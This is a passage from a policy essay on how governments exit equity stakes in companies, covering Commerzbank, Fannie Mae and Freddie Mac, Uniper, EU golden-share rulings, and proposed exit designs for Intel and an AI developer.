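Intel isn't in this position yet. It raised far more from private investors in August 2026 than the government has paid it. Its shareholders still bear most of the foundry's losses, and the company can't be sure of another government payment. The budget constraint looks softer at MP Materials, whose earnings the Defense Department guarantees, and selling the Department's shares wouldn't harden it.

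### The wrong buyer

A government may be willing to sell its stake but object to the highest bidder. In 1986 Britain dropped talks about selling parts of British Leyland to Ford and General Motors after members of parliament protested against American ownership. Germany has had the same problem selling its stake in Commerzbank for more than two years.

The German state's holding in Commerzbank peaked at 25.1% and had fallen to 16.49% by September 2024. On 3 September the government announced that it had achieved its aim of stabilising the bank, which had been profitable since 2021, and would start selling its shares (German Finance Agency's *Federal government reduces stake in Commerzbank* (2024)). A week later it offered 53.1 million shares, or 4.49% of the bank, in an overnight block sale.

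The Italian bank UniCredit bought the entire first block of Commerzbank shares sold by the German government, after bidding far more than anyone else. It paid €13.20 a share, above the day's closing price of €12.60, and the state received €702 million. Block sales usually need a discount, so this one went better financially than most. The German Finance Agency's *Federal government successfully places first block of shares in Commerzbank* (2024) describes the sale as the first step towards a full exit.

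But UniCredit had already been quietly building a stake, and the sale made it one of Commerzbank's largest shareholders. Within two weeks it had raised its position to about 21% through further contracts linked to Commerzbank shares, according to UniCredit (2024).

The finance ministry at first wanted to keep selling at the best price, even if UniCredit ended up with more shares. But BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that every sale needed unanimous approval from a committee that included the chancellor's office. On 20 September the government announced that it would sell no more shares "until further notice", and it wouldn't sell any back to Commerzbank either (BNN Bloomberg, *Germany Halts Commerzbank Share Sales to Block Any UniCredit Bid*, 2024).

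Members of parliament later asked why the government hadn't split the block among several buyers. The finance ministry replied that a limit per buyer would have lowered the price and probably breached EU state-aid rules. A limit also wouldn't have kept the shares from UniCredit for long, because the other buyers could have sold theirs to it the next morning and kept the profit that instead went to the state.

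The German government's refusal to sell its Commerzbank shares didn't stop UniCredit's takeover, because UniCredit could buy from other shareholders. In June 2026 the government rejected UniCredit's offer to exchange UniCredit shares for Commerzbank shares (trend.at, *Deutsche Regierung lehnt Commerzbank-Übernahmeangebot ab*, 2026). By July UniCredit owned almost half of the bank, which the government called unacceptable. In August Chancellor Friedrich Merz's government signalled that it might sell after all (Andersen, *Merz vänder*, 2026).

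On 19 November UniCredit and the German government announced an agreement. UniCredit will keep the headquarters and stock market listing of its enlarged German business in Frankfurt, and the government has dropped its demand to name two members of Commerzbank's supervisory board. UniCredit's chief executive, Andrea Orcel, wrote that the agreement "set the basis for the disposal of the government's stake", but the finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, made no commitment to sell (Gulf Times' *UniCredit, Germany reach deal on Commerzbank takeover* (2026)).

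The state still owns 13.3% of Commerzbank, 18 years after the rescue. That is a larger percentage than after the 2024 sale, probably because Commerzbank has since bought back and cancelled shares. The share price is much higher than in 2024, but the government's bargaining position may be worse. A new investor has little reason to want a minority holding in a bank that UniCredit controls, so UniCredit is now the obvious buyer for the whole block.

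Washington could face the same problem with Intel. The agreement requires the government to spread its shares among many buyers, but nothing prevents those buyers from reselling them to a single company. The government has ways to stop an unwelcome buyer without owning shares, though. It can review a foreign takeover on national security grounds and challenge an American one under competition law.

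### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The US government has controlled Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two of the country's largest financial companies, since 2008 under an arrangement it introduced as temporary. The companies buy home loans from banks, bundle them into securities, and promise to cover the payments to investors if homeowners default.

Private shareholders owned Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before 2008, but lenders assumed the government would never let them fail. This implicit guarantee let the companies borrow cheaply and operate with very little capital. By 2008 the companies owned or guaranteed about $5 trillion of mortgages, close to half of the US total.

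As house prices fell, the companies' losses threatened to exceed their capital. In September 2008 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, placed them in conservatorship, a legal status in which a regulator runs a troubled company to restore it to health. The Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, called the next period a "time out" during which politicians could decide the companies' future.

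The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion, and later raised the limit. In return, it received senior preferred shares with a 10% yearly dividend, and warrants to buy 79.9% of each company's common shares for almost nothing. The warrants probably stopped at 79.9% because a stake of 80% might have forced the government to count the companies' enormous debts as its own.

By 2012 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had drawn about $187 billion from the Treasury. They owed it almost $19 billion a year in dividends, more than they had earned in most years of their history. They drew more Treasury money to pay those dividends, which raised the next year's dividend.

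That August, the Treasury and the regulator replaced the 10% dividend with a "net worth sweep". From 2013, the companies had to pay the Treasury the amount by which their assets exceeded their debts, minus a small reserve that would shrink to nothing by 2018. This ended the circular borrowing, but it also stopped the companies from building up the capital they would need to survive alone. The Treasury said it wouldn't allow them to "retain profits, rebuild capital, and return to the market in their prior form".

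As the housing market recovered, Fannie Mae paid the Treasury $59 billion for a single quarter in 2013. By 2019 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had paid about $300 billion, over $100 billion more than they had drawn. The agreements counted these payments as dividends, not repayments, so the companies still owed the full amount. Shareholders sued, but in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) the Supreme Court ruled that the regulator had acted within its powers when it agreed to send nearly all the companies' profits to the Treasury.

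Congress never decided the companies' future. The Senate's banking committee approved a bill in 2014 that would have closed them and created a new system, but the full Senate never voted on it.

In 2019 and 2021 the first Trump administration let the companies start keeping their profits. But each dollar they keep adds a dollar to the Treasury's liquidation preference, the amount it must receive before other shareholders get anything. By the end of 2024 the preference was about $340 billion, while the two companies' combined net worth was about $154 billion.

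This makes any sale of shares a political problem. Suppose investors think the two companies would be worth $300 billion once free. If the Treasury insists on its $340 billion, the existing shareholders get nothing, and they will sue again. If it cancels the claim and uses its warrants instead, it will own about $240 billion of the shares. The other $60 billion will belong to private shareholders, including hedge funds that bought when the shares were nearly worthless. (Both companies also have other preferred shares, which this example ignores.)

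A sale could also raise mortgage rates. Investors lend cheaply to American homeowners because they trust the government to back the two companies, and they might charge more if they came to doubt that. If the rate on a new 30-year loan of $400,000 rose from 6.5% to 7%, the borrower would pay about $133 more each month. Few presidents would want to be blamed for that increase. The government could promise to keep backing the companies, but it would then still bear the risk of their losses after selling its shares.

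Trump returned to office wanting to sell shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Newspapers reported in August 2025 that an offering could come by the end of that year, but it didn't. In June 2026 analysts predicted more delay after Trump gave Bill Pulte, who heads the companies' regulator, a second job in charge of the intelligence agencies (Martinez, 2026, *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions*). On 20 October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he imagined that the administration would tackle the ownership structure "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). By mid-November Pascus (2026) was describing the plan as having failed, in *How the push to privatization fell apart*.

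The Treasury's warrants expire in September 2028. *Influential investor updates Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac outlook* (Sinnock, 2026) reports that Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 crisis, is watching a 2028 deadline as well as the liquidation preference. But the Treasury can exercise its warrants without selling any of the shares it receives.

### How often governments keep control

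*Government Control of Privatized Firms* (2009), by Bernardo Bortolotti and Mara Faccio, measures how much control governments keep over companies they privatise. It follows 141 privatised companies in rich countries from 1996 to 2000. For each company, Bortolotti and Faccio traced chains of holding companies to find out who ultimately had the most votes, and checked whether the government held a golden share or similar powers.

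At the end of 2000, after the largest wave of privatisation in history, governments still controlled 88 of the 141 privatised companies studied (62.4%). Countries with a civil-law tradition, such as France and Italy, tended to keep large shareholdings. Common-law countries such as Britain more often sold the shares but kept a golden share, which carries special control rights. Looking only at shareholdings would therefore make common-law governments seem to have given up far more control than they had.

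The study is a better guide to the veto over US Steel than to the Intel stake, which never gave the government control. Most of the 141 companies in the sample had once belonged to the state, and many were utilities, telephone companies or oil companies that governments consider essential. The figure has probably fallen since 2000, partly because the European Court of Justice struck down several golden shares from 2002 onwards.

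A government that keeps some shares may be trying to reassure buyers, as Enrico Perotti argued in 1995, rather than being reluctant to sell. Investors in a newly privatised telephone company may fear that the state will cut the prices the company is allowed to charge once they have bought their shares. A government that still owns 40% of the company would bear 40% of the loss, so investors believe its promises and pay more. Perotti's theory explains why governments sell in stages better than it explains why so many keep control long after the company has earned investors' trust. Bortolotti and Faccio didn't find that government control lowered the companies' market value, so shareholders may have put little pressure on governments to sell.

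### Why temporary measures last

The political scientist Paul Pierson offers a general explanation in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). A policy is path-dependent when each step makes the next step in the same direction easier and a change of direction harder. This happens because people invest in the policy, learn its rules and make plans that work only if others keep relying on it. Once enough people have done this, ending the policy hurts them badly, even if a different choice at the start would have been better for everyone.

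Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac show how a stake becomes hard to give up when people rely on it. Banks make 30-year loans because they expect to sell them, investors buy the securities because they expect government support, and families buy houses at prices that depend on cheap mortgages. This reliance helps explain how the conservatorship has lasted 18 years without anyone having to plan for it.

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs examines American government through two world wars and the Depression and finds a ratchet effect. Government grows during a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to the size it would otherwise have had. Officials keep some of their new powers, and the public gets used to them.

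The completed sales are hard to explain under either theory. The US government sold every share it had bought in Citigroup, AIG and General Motors within about five years. Britain also sold all its shares in NatWest, and Germany all its shares in Lufthansa. If emergency measures were never fully reversed, governments would still hold some of those shares.

Of eight large stakes that governments took in the 2008 crisis, they have sold five (Citigroup, AIG, General Motors, NatWest and Lloyds) and still hold three (Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Commerzbank). Eight cases are too few to prove much, but Pierson's theory helps explain why the US government sold some stakes and kept others. Few people had arranged their affairs around the Treasury's ownership of GM, and the company wanted it to end, whereas millions of borrowers depend on the government's support for Fannie Mae. The theory fits Commerzbank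 less well, since the German government kept its shares mainly because of who wanted to buy them.

Higgs's theory fits legal powers better than shareholdings. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in response to the Korean War, and 75 years later it was the most likely legal basis for the government's purchase of shares in MP Materials. Fannie Mae began as a subsidiary of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, the Depression agency that bought preferred shares in thousands of banks. The government got rid of the bank shares and closed the agency in the 1950s, but Fannie Mae survived.

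### The case that shares are easy to reverse

People who worry less about government stakes argue that small holdings in listed companies are among the easiest interventions to end. The government doesn't need the company or its competitors to agree, and thousands of investors are ready to buy. If the Commerce Department sold its Intel shares to pension funds, Intel would have the same cash, factories and customers, and the Treasury would receive billions of dollars.

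Companies that receive a subsidy lose money when it ends, so they fight to keep it. In 1954 Congress began to subsidise wool and mohair, the hair of Angora goats, partly because the army needed wool for uniforms. Congress ended the payments in the 1990s, long after the army had switched to other fabrics, and brought them back in 2002.

Tariffs are also hard to give up. In 1964 the United States put a 25% tariff on imported light trucks in retaliation for European duties on American chicken. The dispute is long over, but the tariff remains because American truck makers have come to depend on it. A president can lower many tariffs by proclamation, just as he can order a share sale, but companies that lose their protection may have to close factories.

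This argument is right about the mechanics, and it applies to Intel better than to almost any other stake in the portfolio. It doesn't apply to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, where the government has control and a huge preferred claim, and provides a guarantee. It also doesn't cover the US Steel veto or the MP Materials price floor, which are closer to regulation and subsidy.

The German government's stake in Commerzbank should be easy to sell. It is a minority holding of ordinary shares in a large listed bank, and a buyer has wanted it for two years. The government could have sold at almost any time but chose not to. Taiwan's government could also sell its remaining 6.4% of TSMC within months, but has kept it for two decades.

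When a government can sell a stake easily, it can also buy back in more easily. Germany sold its last shares in Lufthansa in 1997, after decades of state ownership, then bought a fifth of the airline in 2020 when the pandemic grounded its planes. It had sold all of those shares a little over two years later, but Lufthansa's lenders now have little reason to think the government would let the airline fail next time.

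## How can a stake be designed to end?

Germany agreed to a deadline for selling its Lufthansa shares when it bought them, but the US government did not agree to one for its Intel shares. A deadline is easier to agree on before the purchase, when the company still wants the money and no official has a gain or loss to defend.

### Datta's test

Datta, who works on industrial policy at the think tanks Employ America and the Institute for Progress, wants agencies to answer four questions before they take equity in a company. Do they have a defensible legal power to take it, and have they told the public what that power is? What problem would the equity solve? Could a loan, tax credit or purchase guarantee solve it instead? How will the government end its stake?

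The Intel deal does badly on this test. Commerce has never published a detailed legal case, Intel could already sell shares to private investors, and the agreement has no exit plan. MP Materials is a harder case. Datta thinks the company might have raised its capital privately, because the government was already guaranteeing its prices, sales and earnings. But the public would then have carried much of the risk while private investors took the gains, and he accepts that a stake may be the right way to address that.

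He wants the exit to be as automatic as possible, so that politicians have no decision to influence. In a start-up, the government's shares could be the first sold when the company lists on the stock market. If the money was meant to carry a company through a long development period, the sale could begin when the company reaches a set level of production or gets its technology working at scale.

For a large holding, the government could hire a specialist to sell it gradually. TARP used private asset managers, although the Treasury kept the final say. After a uranium enrichment plant in Ohio closed, the metals trader Traxys handled the sale of more than 7,000 tonnes of the plant's uranium while limiting the disruption to the market.

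### When the company misses its targets

Suppose the government agrees to sell its stake in a magnet maker once the company produces 1,000 tonnes a year, which is expected by 2029. In 2029 the company produces only 600 tonnes and is losing money, but the army depends on it. If the sale has to wait for 1,000 tonnes, the government could keep its stake indefinitely. Under a rule like this, the government keeps its stakes in the least successful companies the longest.

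A fixed date would get the government out, but selling mechanically could destroy value and harm national security. Letting officials decide when to sell would bring back the political pressure that the fixed date was supposed to remove. Datta concedes that he has no rule for resolving this. His best suggestion is to give the decision to people whom politicians can't easily pressure.

The dilemma is a little milder than he suggests, because selling existing shares takes no money out of the company. If the army still needs the magnets, the government can sign a purchase contract or make a loan, and Congress can see what that costs. A company that needs new capital to survive is a harder case, but the government would have to decide whether to provide it even if it had sold its shares years earlier.

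### What each design would end

| Design | Selling the shares | Ending special rights | Ending expected support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants instead of shares | Nothing to sell if they expire unused | No votes to give up | No effect |
| Non-voting shares | Still has to happen | No votes to give up | No effect |
| Veto with an end date | No effect | Happens automatically | Little effect |
| Fixed sale date | Required | Only if the contract says so | Little effect |
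| Independent trustee | Easier, but not required | Takes votes away from ministers | Little effect |
| Transfer to a diversified fund | Gradual, if the fund has to diversify | Only if the agency gives them up too | Some effect |

Warrants leave the least behind when a stake ends. Harrell notes that the government took warrants in U.S. airlines in return for pandemic aid in 2020 and 2021. The Treasury auctioned them in 2024 without ever becoming an airline shareholder. But the government had also aided airlines after the September 2001 attacks, and took warrants from some of them then too. Even with the warrants gone, airlines' lenders have seen the government step in twice in 20 years and may expect it to do so again.

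Non-voting shares give the government one less way to interfere in a company, but they can be hard to sell because many buyers want votes. A contract can solve this by converting them into ordinary voting shares when the government sells.

How much a trustee helps to end a government stake depends on the trustee's instructions. In 2009 three trustees took charge of the US government's stake of almost 80% in AIG, and they voted the shares until the Treasury took over in 2011. This kept officials out of AIG's shareholder votes but didn't commit anyone to a sale. Britain told the managers of its NatWest shares to get value for money, which didn't commit anyone to a sale either. A trustee ordered to sell a tenth of the holding every six months would have much less to argue about with ministers.

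Moving a stake into a diversified fund works only if the fund has to diversify. Taiwan's fund didn't have to, and TSMC came to make up about 85% of it. If a new American fund started with the $16.7 billion of Intel shares that Commerce could sell in late November, and no company could exceed 5% of the fund's value, it would have to sell nearly $16 billion of those shares. The rule would force a sale, as a sale date would, and the public would keep the wealth in other companies' shares.

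### Uniper's deadline

Uniper was Germany's largest gas importer. When Russia cut off its supplies in 2022, Uniper had to buy gas at far higher prices to meet its supply commitments to hundreds of municipal utilities, and the losses nearly destroyed it. The German government acquired about 99% of the company. European Union law restricts government aid to companies, so the rescue needed approval from the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

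The Commission approved up to €34.5 billion in aid for Uniper in December 2022, of which Germany used about €13.5 billion. Under the conditions, reprinted by NS Energy, Germany had to write an exit strategy by the end of 2023 and reduce its holding to at most 25% plus one share by the end of 2028. Uniper had to sell several businesses, including the Datteln IV power plant, and couldn't buy other companies before the end of 2026 unless its survival depended on it. A trustee reports to the Commission on compliance.

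The Commission also banned bonuses for Uniper's top managers, which gave them a personal reason to want the state out. But the ban ends when Germany cuts its stake to the 25% limit or at the end of 2026, whichever comes first. The managers can therefore receive bonuses again two years before the deadline, even if Germany hasn't sold a share.

The sale of Uniper began in May 2026, with up to 74.12% of the company on offer. Enerdata's *Germany starts process to privatise Uniper by selling its shares* (2026) reported that the government expected to finish the transactions by November and was considering a stock market listing in January 2027. The government missed that timetable, and at the start of November it still owned 99.12% and had only non-binding bids. The bidders included the Norwegian energy company Equinor, the investment firm Apollo, the Czech group EPH, and the German power company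 RWE together with the investment firm KKR, according to trend's *RWE-Interesse an Uniper konkreter* (2026).

A joint bid from Brookfield and the Canadian pension fund CPPIB has reached the next round of the Uniper sale, according to Seyfferth (2026) in *Uniper-Verkauf*, citing Reuters. On 17 November, Pattanaik (2026) still described the sale as a plan in *Uniper sets $6.6bn investment strategy as government plans stake sale*.

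Even if Germany meets the deadline, it will keep a veto. Under German company law, a shareholder with more than a quarter of the votes can block mergers, changes to the company's charter and most issues of new shares. The Commission allows Germany to keep at most 25% plus one share, which is just enough to block these decisions. The finance ministry has confirmed that it means to keep that full stake, according to ION Analytics' *Uniper M&A, re-IPO teams jostle to set narrative for privatisation pathway*.

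Political constraints put buyers off. One person involved told ION that a new owner could face intolerable political pressure if it tried to cut staff or move Uniper's headquarters out of Düsseldorf. "The more political constraints, the fewer bidders," a lawyer told Steitz, in *Exclusive-Potential Uniper buyers include Canada's CPPIB, Czech EPH, sources say*.

Taxpayers may or may not get their money back. Uniper repaid about €2.6 billion in March 2025, according to *Uniper returns €2.6 billion state aid to German government* (2025), which leaves €10.9 billion to recover. Steitz's sources valued the company at €8.8 billion to €11.4 billion. One of ION's sources estimated about €13.2 billion by applying a 30% discount for a new listing to Uniper's market value of €18.8 billion. That market value is based on trading in less than 1% of the shares. Across these estimates, the German state's result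 would range from a loss of €2.2 billion to a gain of €2.2 billion, before its borrowing costs.

The Commission can't sell the shares itself. If Germany misses the deadline, Germany has to submit a restructuring plan, which could mean giving up more of Uniper's business. The conditions are also negotiable. The same 2028 limit applies to SEFE, formerly the German arm of Russia's Gazprom, according to *Veräußerung von Energieunternehmen und Sicherung von Energieinfrastruktur* (Kellner, Bär and colleagues, 2025). SEFE was also banned from making acquisitions, but the Commission let it buy the rest of a gas network operator it half owned in return for more divestments and another mechanism for recovering aid, according to *Takeover of energy company SEFE, European Commission approves Germany's revised commitments* (Vanderhulst).

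Germany can change the terms, but it has to ask another party and make a concession, whereas a government that sets its own deadline can usually change it without conceding anything.

### How Europe's courts ended vetoes

The EU has also forced governments to give up special rights. From 2000, the European Commission challenged golden shares at the European Court of Justice under EU law protecting the free movement of capital between member countries, and it won most of the cases. The Court reasoned that a government veto discourages investors from other countries, so a government must justify the veto by a real public need, such as security, and limit it to what that need requires.

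On the same day in June 2002, the European Court of Justice ruled against France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine and upheld Belgium's power to block sales of gas pipelines. Investors needed the French state's approval to hold more than 10%, 20% or a third of Elf-Aquitaine. The Court accepted that France might need to protect its oil supply in a crisis, but the rules didn't tell investors when the state would refuse. Belgium could block a sale only after the event and within a short time limit, and it had to give reasons that a court could review.

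Britain lost a court case in 2003 over its special share in the airport operator BAA. It had argued that the veto was just a clause in a company's articles that shareholders had accepted. Spain lost a case the same day, and the Netherlands lost one in 2006.

A government can lose a court case over its special shareholder rights and still keep much of its power. A 1960 law on Volkswagen capped any shareholder's votes at 20%, gave the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony seats on the supervisory board, and required a majority of more than 80% for major decisions. Lower Saxony owned about 20%, so it could block them. After the European Court of Justice ruled against the law in 2007, Germany dropped the cap and the guaranteed seats but kept the 80% rule. The European Commission sued again and lost in 2013.

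Italy replaced its golden shares in 2012 with a law that lets the government block or set conditions on deals in sectors such as defence, energy and telecoms, including deals involving companies the state has never owned.

The US has no equivalent of the EU's rule, or of the Commission to enforce it in court. The veto over U.S. Steel is closer to the French type than the Belgian one, because the published terms list many decisions that need consent but not the grounds for refusing it. Congress could require future vetoes to follow the Belgian pattern and expire after a set number of years. An official who wanted to keep one would then have to justify it.

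### Lincicome's proposal

Lincicome wants Congress to set hard terms now for selling the government's stakes, before they become permanent. He points out that no rules currently govern what an administration can buy, what it has to disclose or when it can sell. He thinks the Senate's plan to authorise Pentagon stakes is the wrong approach.

The usual objection to a deadline is that buyers who know the government must sell by December can wait until November and offer less. The seriousness of this problem depends on the number of buyers. Waiting could work very well if a start-up's shares have only one or two possible buyers. It would hardly work with Intel, because thousands of investors compete for its shares and anyone who holds out for a bargain will lose them to someone who doesn't.

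The European cases are mildly reassuring. Germany sold its Lufthansa shares 13 months early and at a profit. The number of bidders for Uniper should limit their room to stall. But RWE's chief executive said in August that his company wasn't interested, then confirmed in November that it had bid, so buyers do bluff or change their minds. The veto that Germany wants to keep probably lowers the price more than the deadline does.

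A schedule of sales would be safer than a single sale date. Intel has to cooperate with up to two underwritten offerings a year, so Commerce could sell the 290 million shares it owned outright in June through ten equal offerings over five years. Each would be worth about $1.7 billion at the late-November price, less than a tenth of what Intel itself raised in August. The government would get an average of the prices over those years, and no official would have to choose when to sell.

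A deadline would probably also cost taxpayers money, because any political premium in Intel's share price could disappear when Congress passes the law, long before the first sale. Lincicome would presumably accept this loss, since he regards the premium as a distortion, but it would make the law harder to pass.

The wording of a sale requirement also matters. Senator Jon Husted's *INVEST Act* (2026) would require the government to sell its stakes and use the money to pay down debt. A House bill would require a sale only "when commercially feasible" (Cato Institute, 2026), which is close to the test Britain applied to NatWest for 17 years. The Cato post also argues that limits and reporting requirements make a bad policy look responsible and so help it last. A law that orders a sale carries some of the same risk, because government lawyers might cite it as proof that Congress had accepted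 the purchases. Congress could avoid that by stating in the law that it had not accepted them.

### Applying the designs to Intel

Because the Intel agreement is subject to later laws, Congress could impose a sale schedule without the company's consent. The schedule would have to cover the shares in escrow too. Otherwise Commerce could sell all the shares it owned and then receive more from escrow as the government paid Intel for secure chips.

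A production trigger would work badly for Intel. The government cares most about the foundry, so the obvious trigger would be the foundry's sales to outside customers. If the government had to wait to sell its stake until those sales grew from about $300 million a quarter to, say, $2 billion, it might remain a shareholder for many years in a company that was otherwise doing well.

The stake is passive, so it carries few special rights to end, and exchanging it for non-voting shares would change little. The warrant tied to the foundry would remain in force after a sale of the shares, but it expires in August 2030.

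Moving the shares to a fund would take them away from the department that licenses chip exports, though the same president could still give orders to both. The move would do little to change what lenders expect, because Intel would still make secure chips for the military.

### Applying them to an unlisted AI developer

If the government accepted 5% of OpenAI, it could include the terms of its exit in the contract. Datta's rule would have it sell first when the company lists. At the valuation OpenAI wants, the stake would be worth more than three times what Intel raised in August. Selling it all at the listing would compete with OpenAI's own fundraising, so the government would have to spread the sale over several years. If the contract fixed the dates in advance, investors couldn't read each sale as a loss of confidence.

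The listing might slip again or never happen, so the contract would need a fallback. This could be the power to force a listing, which the government negotiated at Westinghouse, or a right to sell in private funding rounds. Making OpenAI buy the shares back would be a poor fallback while the company is losing billions of dollars a year.

Special rights are a harder question at AI developers than at Intel, because some supporters want them to last. A ten-year veto over the release of dangerous models might expire just when the models had become more dangerous. A safety law would work better because it would cover every developer, including those in which the government owned no shares, and would stay in force if the government sold its shares.

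Transferring the stake to a diversified fund would weaken the expectation of a rescue more than the other designs above, for the same reason that Norway is under little pressure to rescue the companies in its fund. Lenders might still expect a rescue if the armed forces or the banks depended on a developer's models, but other developers could take over some of that work, whereas other companies couldn't do the same for Intel's most advanced factories.

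The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* recommends that Congress ban government stakes in AI companies and stop agencies from using their existing powers to acquire them. The government would then have no shares or shareholder vetoes to unwind. Lenders could still expect it to rescue an AI developer, as they expected it to rescue Fannie Mae when private investors owned all its shares.
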